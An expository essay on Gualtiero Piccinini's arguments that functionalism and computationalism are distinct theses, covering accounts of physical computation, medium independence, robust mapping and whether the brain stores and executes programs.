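# Is the mind the brain's software? Gualtiero Piccinini on functionalism and computationalism

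## What do functionalism and computationalism claim, and does either imply the other?

Functionalism is a thesis about what the mind is. A functionalist holds that a state counts as pain because of what causes it, what behaviour it leads to and how it interacts with other mental states, regardless of what it is made of. Computationalism is the thesis that the brain produces intelligent behaviour by computing. Philosophers have often combined the two under the slogan that the mind is the software of the brain, and many have written as though accepting one meant accepting the other.

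Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher at the University of Missouri, argues in two papers that this is a mistake. *Computationalism in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) is a short survey of the debate. *The Mind as Neural Software?* (2010) is longer and more ambitious. In it, Piccinini aims to state both theses clearly enough to show which evidence would count for or against them. He says at the start that he will not evaluate how plausible either one is.

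The functionalism discussed here is an alternative to dualism, behaviourism and the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. It concerns minds as scientific psychology describes them. David Lewis, David Armstrong and others developed a different functionalism, about the everyday understanding of the mind, and did not formulate it in computational terms.

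### Turing machines and the three theses

Much of the debate depends on one example, the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in the 1930s to make computation precise. It has a tape divided into squares, with one symbol on each, and an active device that sits over one square at a time. The device can be in any of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a machine table lists which symbol the device prints, whether it moves, and which state it enters next.

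For example, a very small table can make the device add one to a number written as a row of 1s. The device has a working state and a resting state. When it is working and finds a 1, it leaves the 1 alone, moves one square to the right and keeps working. When it is working and finds a 0, it replaces the 0 with a 1 and rests. If it starts working at the left end of a row of three 1s, with 0s beyond them, it stops with a row of four.

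The table doesn't specify what the device is made of, so it could be brass or silicon. Being in the working state is just responding to 1s and 0s as the table specifies and switching to rest at the right moment. This interested functionalists because they wanted to describe mental states the same way.

Piccinini distinguishes three theses:

- **Functionalism:** the mind is the functional organisation of the brain, or of any functionally equivalent system.
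- **Computationalism:** the functional organisation of the brain is computational.
- **Computational functionalism:** the mind is the computational organisation of the brain.

Functional organisation means the parts of a system, what they do, and how they are arranged and affect one another, so far as these explain what the system can do. Computational functionalism combines functionalism and computationalism. Each thesis comes in stronger and weaker versions, depending on how much of the mind or brain it covers. For example, a philosopher might be a functionalist about belief but not about the way coffee tastes.

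### How the theses ran together

In an earlier historical study, *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states* (2004), Piccinini traced the confusion to papers that Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor wrote in the 1960s, when both worked at MIT.

Putnam began in 1960 with only an analogy. He suggested that mental states relate to brain states as the states in a machine table relate to the physical states of a machine that realises the table. He wanted to deflate the mind–body problem. He argued that a parallel puzzle arises for Turing machines, that this puzzle plainly needs no solution, and that the original must therefore be merely verbal too. At this point Putnam did not think that anyone could write a machine table for a person. He wrote that human mental states "do not form a causally closed system" to the extent that a Turing machine's do.

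Putnam, who founded functionalism, had adopted the view by 1962, in a lecture he published five years later. He held that knowing for certain that a person has some belief involves knowing something about that person's functional organisation. A Turing machine's organisation is given by its machine table, but the description for a human being might be "something quite different and more complicated". Putnam thought it somewhat unlikely that the mind or the brain was a Turing machine, because the transitions between its states were probably a matter of chance and time delays probably mattered. His position was therefore functionalism without computationalism.

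The computational version came in a 1967 paper that Putnam later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). He proposed there, as an empirical hypothesis, that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. In place of the Turing machine he used a "probabilistic automaton", whose table gives the probability of each next state and which has sensory inputs and motor outputs where the Turing machine has a tape. And he now defined the functional organisation of a system, relative to a description of it, as the machine table in that description. The hypothesis has four conditions:

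1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
2. Every such organism has at least one description of the appropriate kind.
3. No such organism divides into parts that each have a description of that kind. (Putnam added this to keep a swarm of bees from counting as a single sufferer.)
4. For each description of that kind there is a set of sensory inputs such that the organism is in pain exactly when it receives some input from the set.

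Putnam said condition 1 was redundant because everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. This is the closest he came to defending the computational part of the view.

Putnam's arguments support functionalism but do not bear on computation. He objected to the identity theory that its defenders would have to find one physical-chemical state common to every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and absent from every creature that cannot feel pain. He objected to behaviourism by comparing two animals with cut motor nerves, one of which also has its sensory nerves cut. Both are paralysed and have the same dispositions to behave, but only the animal with intact sensory nerves would feel pain under the right stimulus. Piccinini points out that Putnam had used versions of both arguments before he adopted computationalism, and that they work just as well without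 it. Putnam gave no separate reason for the step from functional states to machine-table states.

Fodor's contribution concerned psychological explanation. In 1965, borrowing from the psychologist J. A. Deutsch, he compared a psychologist to someone explaining an engine. The engine needs something to lift its valves so that fuel can get in. Fodor called identifying this job "functional analysis." Discovering that a camshaft does the job in this engine, where another engine might use a different part, is a further, mechanical step. Nobody would explain a camshaft by a program, since it works by turning and pushing.

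When Fodor described psychological theories in general, however, he stopped writing about parts and their jobs and wrote about internal states, in the style of Putnam's machine tables. In 1968 he went further and wrote that "the paradigmatic psychological theory is a list of instructions for producing behavior". He was arguing against the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who had attacked the idea that people act skilfully by consulting rules they unconsciously know. A computer carrying out instructions showed how a system could apply rules without an infinite regress of further rules. Fodor's claim is hard to believe as an account of psychology in general, and Piccinini objects that neither Freud nor Skinner put his theory in the form of a list of instructions. Piccinini also insists that dividing a system into components and saying what each is for is different from breaking a task into a sequence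 of elementary operations, a difference Fodor passed over. Someone can break down a task in this way without knowing what components the system has.

Once philosophers treated functional analysis and computational description as the same thing, functionalism implied computationalism by definition. If a functional analysis specifies a system's functional organisation, and every functional analysis is a computational description, then every functional organisation is computational. Refuting computationalism would then refute functionalism too.

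Philosophers continued to run functionalism and computationalism together after they gave up machine tables. Ned Block and Fodor argued in 1972 that mental states could not be machine-table states, partly because a table has finitely many states while a person could be in infinitely many different psychological states, but they still took mental states to be computational. In 1987 William Lycan dropped Turing machines and described the mind as a hierarchy of subsystems with functions to perform, but he still called this a computational theory. Fodor acknowledged in 2000 that philosophers had commonly confused computationalism, a research programme in psychology, with functionalism, a metaphysical doctrine, and he gave his own 1968 paper as an example. By then the distinction was becoming easier to find elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), for example,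 opens with a definition that refers to the role a state plays in a system and doesn't mention computing.

### Mechanisms in place of machine tables

Fodor's admission does not supply a better notion of functional organisation. One candidate is purely causal and defines a system's functional organisation as the whole set of causal relations among its inputs, internal states and outputs. This definition does not assume that the system computes, and philosophers often state functionalism this way.

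Piccinini objects that every physical system has a causal organisation if its state at one moment counts as the input and its state at some later moment as the output. An opaque object, for example, takes in light of all wavelengths and gives back light of some wavelengths, plus heat. A theory that identifies the mind with organisation in this sense therefore doesn't specify which of the brain's countless causal relations have anything to do with thinking. It needs to distinguish the causal properties that explain what a system does from those that don't. The camshaft's power to lift valves helps explain how the engine generates motive power, but the noise it makes does not.

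Piccinini takes the narrower notion he needs from philosophers of science who study mechanisms. On this account, a mechanism *M* with capacities *C* has components *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, whose functions *F* stand in causal, spatial and temporal relations *R*. *M* has *C* because it contains those components, because they have functions *F* in arrangement *R*, and because *F* in that arrangement make up *C*.

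Piccinini's example is the heart. The components are the heart and the arteries, blood is both input and output, and the heart's activity is pumping. The heart is attached to the arteries (a spatial relation), blood enters the arteries after it leaves the heart (a temporal relation), and the pumping causes the blood to enter them (what he calls an active relation). When the heart stops, it remains attached to the arteries, but most of the rest of the organisation lapses. Something that has a function can also fail to perform it. A heart that does not pump is defective, whereas a stone cannot be defective because of the colour it reflects.

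Mechanistic functionalism holds that the brain is the mechanism that has the mind's capacities, and that the mind is the brain's functional organisation. Piccinini thinks this matches what scientists already do when they assign the regulation of daily rhythms to the suprachiasmatic nuclei (two small clusters of cells in the brain), or the storage of records of events to episodic memory. The view is also more demanding than Putnam's, because it defines a functional state by the component it belongs to and the job that component does in that state, as well as by its causes and effects. Even in a Turing machine, the states in the table are states of the active device, not of the tape. It seems to follow that two systems with matching state transitions could still differ in functional organisation if jobs were divided differently among their components.

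The account is weakest on what "function" means, because Piccinini does not choose among three senses he takes from William Wimsatt. A function may be a causal power that matters from some perspective on what a system is doing, one that contributes to the system's working properly, or one that serves a goal. The first sense is the loosest, and someone could presumably take a perspective on the opaque object too, which would bring back some of the old breadth. The stricter senses exclude the object, but they need an account of goals or of proper working, and philosophers disagree about both. This may not matter much for whether functionalism implies computationalism, since none of the three senses involves computation.

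### Two implications that fail

On this understanding of functional organisation, functionalism does not imply computationalism. An engine, for example, has components with functions, and their arrangement explains how it generates motive power, but it computes nothing. So a philosopher can consistently hold that the mind is the brain's functional organisation and that this organisation, like the engine's, is not computational.

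Functionalism implies computationalism only with a further premise, which Piccinini gives as the assumption that all functional states are computational. This premise is false in general, because the engine has functional states that are not computational. A narrower premise, that the functional states of brains are computational, may be true, but it restates computationalism and needs its own evidence.

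Computationalism does not imply functionalism either. Suppose neuroscientists establish that the brain is a computing mechanism and that its computations explain everything people do. Some of the mind might still be a functional property of the brain that is not computational, or a property that is not functional at all. As examples of non-functional properties, Piccinini mentions the brain's physical composition, its speed and even its colour, then adds two more plausible candidates, what mental states are about and how they feel. A computationalist could therefore reject functionalism about pain. They could hold that computation fully explains why a person snatches a hand from a hot stove, but that what makes the person's state pain is how it feels, and that this depends on the chemistry of nerve cells.

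The view may well be wrong. Functionalists will say it is, but they then need an argument about the nature of pain, which the discovery that the brain computes does not provide. To infer functionalism from that discovery, they would have to add the premise that the nature of mental states is entirely computational. Anyone who grants this has already accepted computational functionalism, which Piccinini reports is not very popular, mostly because of worries about consciousness. He calls both bridging premises controversial and finds neither especially plausible.

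### Churchland's argument

The distinction between functionalism and computationalism changes how one should read attacks on functionalism. In *Functionalism at Forty*, Paul Churchland (2005) listed seven claims of what he called classical functionalism and declared all of them mistaken. The first is already a claim about computation, that all cognitive creatures compute the same abstract function, or parts of it, which maps sensory inputs and prior states to motor outputs and subsequent states.

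Churchland used neurobiology to argue against the whole picture. An electronic computer of the time had a clock about 10⁷ times faster than any process in the brain, and its signals also travelled about 10⁷ times faster. He multiplied these figures to give the computer an advantage of fourteen orders of magnitude. Yet brains easily outperformed programmed computers on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. He argued that this was because the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, all act at once to transform one pattern of activity across a population of neurons into another, rather than working through a program step by step. The strengths of these connections also hold what the creature has learned, so the brain has no separate memory to search.

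Piccinini calls it a fallacy to infer from Churchland's account of synapses that functionalism is false. If Churchland is right about synapses, the brain is not a classical computer, meaning one that works more or less like a Turing machine. This refutes functionalism only if functionalism entails classical computationalism, but functionalism does not entail computationalism of any kind. Churchland does not give up computationalism, since he describes the brain as "a massively parallel piece of computational machinery". A mechanistic functionalist can treat the neurons and synapses Churchland describes as the components, and the way they work together as the organisation. Churchland adds that octopus brains or electronic chips could realise the same scheme, a claim functionalists welcome.

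This does not refute the whole article. Churchland was attacking a set of views that had been held together historically, and Putnam's and Fodor's papers show that computing was part of it. Some of his arguments also rest on other premises. For instance, he denies that psychology cannot be reduced to lower-level laws merely because different materials can realise the same mental states. The same wave mechanics explains sound in gases, liquids and solids. A functionalist could accept this and still hold that the mind is functional organisation.

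Churchland also argues that no two people compute exactly the same function, because no two have the same synaptic connections. This observation is harder to set aside, because it raises a difficulty for functionalism even without the claim that brains compute. If the mind is the brain's functional organisation, and no two brains are organised in exactly the same way, a functionalist has to say how similar two organisations must be for both people to count as being in pain. Block and Fodor had raised much the same problem for machine tables in 1972.

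## What does it take for a system to run a program?

The claim that the brain computes is informative only if some things do not compute. Computationalism therefore needs an account of what separates computers from everything else. Piccinini thinks philosophers mostly neglected to give one because they were interested in explaining the mind.

### Galaxies and desks

The oldest answer is the mapping account, which goes back to Putnam's papers of the 1960s. It starts from two descriptions of a system, one physical and one computational, such as a machine table. On this account, if the states in the two descriptions match up, and so do the transitions between states, the system implements the computational description, and that description is its software.

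Piccinini objects that the mapping account turns everything into a computer. Some cosmologists, for example, model the evolution of galaxies with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of finitely many states, and at every step each cell changes state according to a rule about its neighbours. If the model fits a galaxy, the account implies that the galaxy is running the cosmologists' program. It also implies that the galaxy is running indefinitely many other programs, because the cosmologists could have chosen smaller cells, shorter time steps or different rules, or computed the same functions with a Turing machine or a program in C++.

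The same goes for brains. If the mind is the brain's software in this sense, then either there is no fact about which software it is, or the mind is an indefinitely large collection of programs. But an expert can retrieve the program an ordinary computer is running and write it down, instruction by instruction. A laptop may seem to run several programs at once because a single processor switches quickly between them. Some supercomputers do run several at once, because they have several processors, each executing one program at a time.

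The view that everything computes is called pancomputationalism. Piccinini thinks it spread partly through a misreading of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can compute whatever is computable in the informal sense familiar to mathematicians. In 1951 the mathematician John von Neumann made a much bigger claim, that a suitable network of idealised neurons could realise anything that anyone can describe exhaustively and unambiguously. Digital computers can simulate such networks, so many readers concluded that computers can simulate everything and that everything is computational. Neither von Neumann's claim nor these conclusions follow from the thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* also points out that even if a program models a river very well, this doesn't show that the river is computing.

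Putnam, who had turned against computational functionalism by 1988, and the philosopher John Searle used the mapping account to argue that any physical system implements a very large number of computations, perhaps all of them. Suppose someone lists the states that a desk and a web browser each go through in the next minute, then pairs them off in order. By the mapping account, the desk implements the browser. Putnam and Searle inferred that computation depends on the observer in a way that makes it useless for explaining the mind.

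Following Jack Copeland and several others, Piccinini doesn't take this argument very seriously. Meteorologists decide in advance which features of the atmosphere their numbers stand for, and the program then generates a forecast, which can be wrong. But running the browser doesn't generate predictions about the desk. Someone has to find out what the desk did and then build a mapping to fit, so the description comes entirely from the mapping. This reply doesn't apply to the galaxy, because the cosmologists' model does generate descriptions of what galaxies do.

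Other philosophers have tried to repair the mapping account by restricting which mappings count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock that warms up in the morning sun, passing through temperatures *T*, *T*+1, *T*+2 and *T*+3. If *T* and *T*+2 count as 0 and the other two as 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, like a device that keeps inverting its own output. David Chalmers and others require the physical states to cause one another in the way the computation specifies. The rock fails this test because the sun causes its temperature to rise, and in the evening a rock at temperature *T* would cool down instead.

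A causal restriction rules out this description of the rock, but not every computational description of it. Chalmers accepts that everything computes something. A defender of his position can say that the particular computation a system performs explains its behaviour, and that a rock performs a very different one from a laptop. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of triviality, but it doesn't reduce the number of programs the galaxy is running unless there is a way to pick out one of them as the real one.

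### Computation and representation

The semantic account seems to exclude galaxies more easily, because it holds that computing is manipulating representations, and galaxies don't appear to represent anything. Oron Shagrir, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gave the account an unusual defence in *Why we view the brain as a computer* (2006). He grants that people can describe anything as a computer, including a washing machine, but asks why neuroscientists describe the brain this way and not the stomach.

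He answers that they want to explain how the brain performs tasks defined by what its states represent. To reach for an object, for example, the brain may need to work out where the object is relative to the head. It can do so from the position of the image on the retina and the direction of the eyes. A purely electrical and chemical account wouldn't explain why the resulting activity represents the object's location rather than its colour. A computational model explains this by showing that the mathematical relations between the signals correspond to those between the things they represent.

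Shagrir also argues that physical facts can leave open which computation a system is performing. He invents a nerve cell with two input channels, one for brown things and one for cows. Each channel delivers more than 50 millivolts (mV) when its object is present. What the cell computes depends on which voltages count as a 1:

| Inputs | Output of the cell | If 1 means above 50 mV | If 1 means above 25 mV |
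|---|---|---|---|
| Both above 50 mV | 50–100 mV | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| One above 50 mV, one below 25 mV | 25–50 mV | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Both below 25 mV | 0–25 mV | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The cell computes AND if the boundary is at 50 mV and OR if it is at 25 mV, though its electrical activity is the same either way. Shagrir holds that AND is the relevant computation because signals above 50 mV are the ones that represent brown things, cows and brown cows. Only the mathematical side of this content matters, so a cell for black dogs would perform the same computation, since it too would pick out the overlap of two sets.

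One of Piccinini's three objections to the semantic account is that it doesn't capture program execution. Computers and some automatic looms execute programs whether or not their digits stand for anything, while many calculators process meaningful digits without executing programs. This seems right, but representation could still be necessary for computation in general, which is the claim Shagrir defends.

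Another objection is that the semantic account begs the question against computationalists, such as Stephen Stich and Frances Egan, who think content plays no part in identifying computational states. Egan is no longer a good example, but only because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now classes her view as a version of the semantic account, since she identifies computational states by their mathematical content. Shagrir follows her in identifying them this way.

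The objection Piccinini takes most seriously is that computability theorists and computer designers identify computational states without appealing to what those states mean, and that philosophers should defer to them. In reply to an earlier version of this objection, Shagrir agrees that mathematicians can study computation without interpreting the symbols, but denies that this settles what makes a physical process a computation. Piccinini had also objected that the semantic account is circular for anyone who hopes to explain representation in terms of computation. Shagrir accepts the circularity and suggests explaining representation in some other way, perhaps causally. He has continued to defend a semantic view in his book *The Nature of Physical Computation*.

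The imaginary cell is a difficulty for anyone who thinks a component's physics settles what it computes. A critic of the semantic account can still reply that what the cell computes depends on what it is connected to. If the cells that receive its signals respond one way above 50 mV and another way below it, the boundary is at 50 mV and the cell computes AND. This answer requires facts about the rest of the mechanism, but not about anything the signals might represent, such as cows.

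### From digits to programs

Piccinini's own view, the mechanistic account, explains computation in terms of parts and their functions. A digit is a physical state that belongs to exactly one of finitely many types. Its effect on the mechanism determines its type, so replacing a digit changes the computation exactly when the new digit is of a different type. A digit need not stand for a number. A string is an ordered list of digits, any of which can be replaced without disturbing the others. A rule relates input strings, and perhaps internal states, to output strings. A computing mechanism is one whose function is to produce output strings from input strings according to such a rule. A genuine random number generator also produces strings of digits, but it doesn't compute because it follows no rule.

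A parity checker, which reports whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is a very simple computing mechanism. It has two internal states, even and odd, and starts in the even state. Each 1 makes it change state, and each 0 leaves its state unchanged. At the end it outputs 1 if its state is odd and 0 if it is even. Given 1011, it goes to odd, stays there, goes back to even and ends in odd, so it outputs 1. The device contains no instructions. It follows its rule because of how it is wired, and giving it a different task would mean rewiring it.

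A stored-program machine can do the same task in another way. It has a memory and a processor that can perform a small number of basic operations on strings of data. Strings called instructions determine which operation the processor performs. Executing an instruction is just performing the right operation in response to it, and a program is a list of instructions.

Suppose the processor holds a single digit, which starts as 0. If the next piece of data is a 1, the instruction 01 makes the processor flip this digit, while the instruction 10 makes it set the digit to 1. When the memory contains four copies of 01 and the data is 1001, the machine flips its digit twice and outputs 0, as the parity checker did. With four copies of 10 instead, the same machine outputs 1 for the same data, because it now checks whether the string contains any 1s.

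One could redescribe this machine as a fixed device whose longer input consists of the instructions followed by the data. Piccinini distinguishes instructions from data by treating "program" as a functional term. Some strings have the function of determining which operations the processor performs, and the processor performs those operations on other strings. Universal Turing machines, which can compute anything that any Turing machine can, divide the digits on their tape in the same way.

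A stomach is a mechanism with inputs, outputs and a function, but it doesn't compute. Bites of food don't fall into finitely many types whose members all affect digestion in the same way. Piccinini adds that even if they did, a meal would not be a string, because digestion isn't precisely sensitive to the order of the bites. This second argument is less convincing because the parity checker's output doesn't depend on order either. It gives 1 for both 1101 and 1011. Order only affects which states the checker goes through, and something similar might be true of a stomach.

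Many calculators compute without executing programs. If someone presses 21, the division sign, 7 and the equals sign, the input devices deliver data and a command, a processing unit divides, and the display shows 3. The division key selects an operation, but a simple calculator doesn't store a list of such commands and work through it.

When a computer executes a program, the program is a stable state of one of the computer's physical parts. It is stored in memory, and its function is to make the processor perform certain operations in a certain order. This stored state, not a copy of the program written on paper, enables a laptop to edit documents. The galaxy is different because none of its parts stores the cosmologists' program that describes it.

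Piccinini says that philosophers had almost entirely missed this point. Robert Cummins, one of the few to discuss it, took the opposite view, writing in 1983 that programs "aren't causes but abstract objects or play-by-play accounts". Piccinini thinks that Cummins, like Fodor, conflated functional analysis with computational description, so that a program could only be a description. Cummins later told Piccinini in correspondence that "stored programs are certainly causes". He thereby conceded the point about ordinary computers, but his remark doesn't settle whether something without stored instructions, such as a neural network, might execute a program in his weaker sense.

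The appeal to functions also allows for mistakes. Suppose a computer programmed to compute a function *f* malfunctions and gives the wrong output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on a causal mapping or semantic account, the machine has simply computed some other function *g*. On the mechanistic account, it has failed to do what it was supposed to do.

### From digits to medium independence

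Piccinini no longer defines computation in general by strings of digits. That definition excluded analog computers, which work on continuously varying quantities, and he used to say that these were computers in name only. In a blog post, *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, he explained that he had come to find such a narrow definition unhelpful because many sciences, including neuroscience, use the word more broadly. He wanted a broader definition that still did not refer to representation.

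He found one in the philosopher Justin Garson's work on the early history of neuroscience. Garson had noticed that the pattern in a sequence of nerve impulses could occur in many different physical mechanisms, and called this medium independence. In Piccinini's version, a process is medium-independent if its definition mentions only certain ways the medium can vary, and not what the medium is. He contrasts this with a mousetrap, which can be built in many ways but has to catch mice. Checking parity only requires something with suitable distinguishable states, which voltages, gears or water could provide.

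Piccinini put this idea at the centre of his 2015 book on physical computation. *Non-Computational Functionalism* (Piccinini, 2018) restates the definition of a computing mechanism as one whose teleological, or goal-serving, function is to manipulate medium-independent vehicles (the things it processes) according to a rule. The new definition includes both digital and analog computation. It also gives a better reason for excluding the stomach, since digestion is defined by what happens to food and so is not medium-independent.

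Critics have concentrated on this notion. In *The case against medium independence* (2024), Mazviita Chirimuuta finds it implausible as an account of biological cognition because, she argues, a system can use its resources efficiently only by exploiting physical properties specific to its scale. A code that could work at any scale would be inefficient at all of them. She may be right about how brains save energy, but efficiency is a property of an implementation. Although the energy a chip uses to add two numbers depends on its materials, it doesn't follow that addition itself depends on them.

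Marcin Miłkowski raises a different problem in *Mapping robustly mechanisms out*. He argues that one can explain the explosion of hydrogen and oxygen in terms of degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which a system can vary. If so, it is unclear why such descriptions should have any special connection with computation. Piccinini's definition also requires a rule and a teleological function, which an explosion lacks, but then the definition relies heavily on those conditions to distinguish computation from other physical processes.

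### A mapping account after all?

Piccinini's latest change is more surprising. Anderson and Piccinini (2024), in *The Physical Signature of Computation*, defend a mapping account. Piccinini and his co-author Neal Anderson argue that mapping can be adequate if it meets strict physical constraints. Their "robust mapping account" has three conditions:

1. The system has physical states, belonging to its subsystems, that map onto every value of every variable in the computation.
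2. The transitions between physical states map onto the transitions between computational states.
3. Each physical state carries exactly as much information about the future course of the computation as the computational state it maps onto.

The warming rock fails the third condition because its physical state carries too much information. Someone who knows only that the current state is 0 can infer that the next one is 1, but someone who knows that the temperature is *T*+2 can also infer that this is the second 0 in the sequence. In a well-made parity checker, by contrast, slightly different voltages may all count as the odd state, and knowing which one is present reveals nothing more about what the checker will compute. Anderson and Piccinini conclude in *Introductory remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* that the account rules out both the claim that every system performs a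 great many computations and the weaker claim that every system performs at least one.

This revises part of the earlier case against mapping. In 2009 Piccinini wrote that anyone who wanted a narrower notion of computation than restricted mappings allowed would "have to look beyond the mapping account". He now thinks a mapping with the right restrictions can provide that notion. He still objects to easy mappings. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which describes the robust account and cites work from 2025, still uses the galaxy example against the view that everything computes. It also includes a newer argument from the 2024 book. Matching physical states with computational ones requires ignoring much of the microscopic causal structure, even in circuits that engineers have built to compute. A computational description of an ordinary object is therefore very unlikely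 to mirror that object's causal structure.

In the review *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, Kersten (2026) asks whether the mechanistic account has become obsolete. Miłkowski, another reviewer, has a similar doubt. Anderson and Piccinini reply to *Mapping robustly mechanisms out* that mechanistic accounts can incorporate the robust mapping conditions, and that the first condition is already essentially mechanistic. They also say that a system can compute even if it is too large for anyone to use.

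Mechanisms still seem necessary, at least for program execution. The fixed parity checker and the stored-program machine can both map robustly onto the same parity computation, but only the stored-program machine is executing a program. To find this out, one has to look inside for a processor and stored instructions.

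## What would the brain have to be like for the mind to be its software?

If the mind is literally the brain's software, neuroscientists should be able to find the parts of the brain that store and run it. Piccinini divides this literal software thesis into two claims. The first is that the brain helps to produce behaviour by storing and executing programs. The second is that the mind consists of those programs, perhaps together with the states and processes that running them generates.

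Many people who compare minds with computers don't mean that the brain stores and executes programs. Piccinini thinks that Turing, von Neumann, Fodor and the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were all attracted to program execution as an explanation, but that Putnam, Cummins and Churchland would deny that the brain works this way. He offers them a generalised reading, on which the mind is the computational organisation of the brain, or some aspect of it, whatever kind of computing mechanism the brain turns out to be. A brain that worked on the same principle as the wired parity checker, with no program, would satisfy this reading.

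The generalised reading also explains less than the literal thesis. According to the literal thesis, people learn new skills by acquiring programs and move between tasks by switching programs. Someone who holds only that the brain computes needs another explanation of how people do these things.

### Programs in an idle brain

The literal thesis requires the brain to have memory components that hold programs and at least one processor that executes them. It also implies that the same mind could run on different hardware, as the same program can run on different computers. Psychologists could then work out which programs people run without knowing how neurons implement them.

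The biggest surprise, according to Piccinini, is that the mind would be a stable state of a part of the brain. A brain that is processing no data might still have a mind, as long as its programs are still physically there, just as a laptop still contains its word processor when it is off. Piccinini admits that this offends some people's intuitions, but he finds it plausible because people who are asleep still have minds. He borrows Armstrong's description of such minds as "causally quiescent".

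Sleep is an imperfect example, because a sleeping brain is very active. A frozen brain would be closer to a laptop that is off, and it is much less obvious that a frozen brain has a mind. Here a defender of the literal thesis could use the "perhaps" in the second claim. If the mind includes the states that running the programs generates, an idle brain has at most part of a mind.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle the question

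Computationalists often thought that neuroscience was irrelevant to their hypothesis, since different kinds of hardware can run the same software. Piccinini replies that this assumes the brain is the sort of machine that can run software. AI researchers can ask whether a computer can be programmed to do everything minds do, and psychologists can ask whether program execution would explain mental capacities. Neither group would learn from this whether the brain executes programs, because a programmed computer might do what the brain does in a different way. Psychologists could safely leave the hardware to neuroscientists only if neuroscientists found machinery in the brain for running programs.

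Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that brains are finite, so without external memory they can do no more than a very large finite-state automaton, a device with finitely many internal states (the parity checker has two). Engineers can build devices with the same abilities in many ways. Some would store programs, some would have fixed wiring and some would not be digital, so behaviour alone doesn't show which kind is producing it.

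Piccinini wrote in the 2010 paper that only neuroscience can effectively test whether the brain is a program-controlled computer. In the 2009 survey, he made the milder claim that the main evidence for or against computationalism comes from neuroscience but that psychology and AI are relevant too. The milder claim seems right. If people's errors and reaction times don't fit a proposed program, psychologists have a good reason to reject it, even though a perfect fit wouldn't show that the brain contains it.

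### Why everyone should be a connectionist

Since the 1980s, classicists and connectionists have carried on much of the argument about what sort of machine the brain is. Classicists hold that thinking is computation over sentence-like structures in what Fodor called a language of thought. Connectionists explain thinking by networks of simple units that are somewhat like neurons. Many readers took connectionism to be an alternative to computationalism, though many connectionists hold that their networks compute.

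In its most general contemporary form, Piccinini says, connectionism is only the claim that the activity of neural networks explains behaviour. He calls this "a platitude", since the brain is the organ of cognition and does its work through networks of neurons. Everyone should therefore be a connectionist in this sense, including classicists. They disagree about what the networks do:

- **Classicism:** they compute by manipulating sentence-like structures.
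- **Computational connectionism:** they compute, but not in the classical way.
- **Anti-computational connectionism:** they explain behaviour by doing something other than computing, for example because their signals are not of the right kind.

Piccinini blames some of the confusion on an older form of connectionism, which explained behaviour through changes in the connections between stimuli and responses. Classicists attack this older view. Connectionists reply, correctly, that the brain is made of neural networks, but this doesn't refute classicism.

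A classicist can also reject the literal software thesis. A machine could manipulate sentence-like structures because of how it is wired, with no stored instructions.

### From nerve impulses to flexible behaviour

Computationalism began as a theory of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts argued that the brain is a kind of digital computing machine, mainly because neurons send all-or-none signals. A neuron either fires, sending an impulse of fixed strength, or it doesn't. Networks of idealised neurons can carry out logical operations. For example, a neuron that fires only when two others fire together computes AND, and one that fires when either of them does computes OR. In 1945 von Neumann used these idealised neurons to describe the design of a general-purpose digital computer, which is partly why computer parts resemble neurons.

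Piccinini objects that all-or-none signals don't by themselves make something a computer. A mousetrap also goes off completely or not at all. For neurons to compute as McCulloch and Pitts proposed, their impulses would have to work as digits in strings, and showing that they do requires separate evidence.

The argument from the Church–Turing thesis is weaker still. It reaches a conclusion about the brain only by assuming that the brain works by following algorithms, which is what the argument was supposed to show. In his doctoral dissertation, *Computations and Computers in the Sciences of Mind and Brain*, Piccinini (2003) concluded that all such arguments are unsound.

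Piccinini took the argument from cognitive flexibility much more seriously. People can learn an indefinite range of behaviours and solve an indefinite range of problems. Computers are flexible because they can execute different instructions for different tasks, and perhaps people are flexible for the same reason. In 2009 he called this one of the most powerful arguments for computationalism, because nobody had a well worked-out alternative explanation of high-level skills such as problem solving. The argument supports the literal thesis in particular, because it explains flexibility by stored instructions.

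### Are networks less flexible than computers?

In a footnote to the 2010 paper, Piccinini wrote that connectionist networks do not store and execute programs, "which is why their behavior is not as flexible as that of digital computers". This was reasonable for the networks of the time, but in 2026 it is hard to defend as a general claim. A single language model can translate a letter, write working software and prove a theorem, all with the same connection strengths.

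The abilities to combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly have provided some of the strongest evidence for treating minds as symbolic systems. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that modern neural networks have similar abilities. Piccinini now writes that language models, which he classes as nonclassical, handle human language vastly better than symbolic systems do.

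Language models run on digital chips, which do execute programs. But those programs specify how the chips do the network's arithmetic, and they can stay the same whether the model is translating or proving something. The model's flexibility therefore doesn't come from switching between programs, as a laptop's does.

The prompt, the text a user gives the model, is a better candidate for the program. Like a program, it is a stored string that affects what the machine does with other strings, such as the letter to be translated. On Piccinini's account, however, an instruction selects one of a processor's basic operations. In a typical language model, the word "translate" doesn't select an operation. The model puts the request and the letter through the same layers of arithmetic. In Piccinini's strict sense, then, the prompt seems to be input rather than a program.

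Similarly, Piccinini says, people can follow any sequence of spoken or written instructions on any data, as long as they can memorise both. This makes them equivalent to a universal computer until they run out of memory, which usually happens quickly. For all anyone knows, he says, the brain follows such instructions without digital codes and without separating memory from processing.

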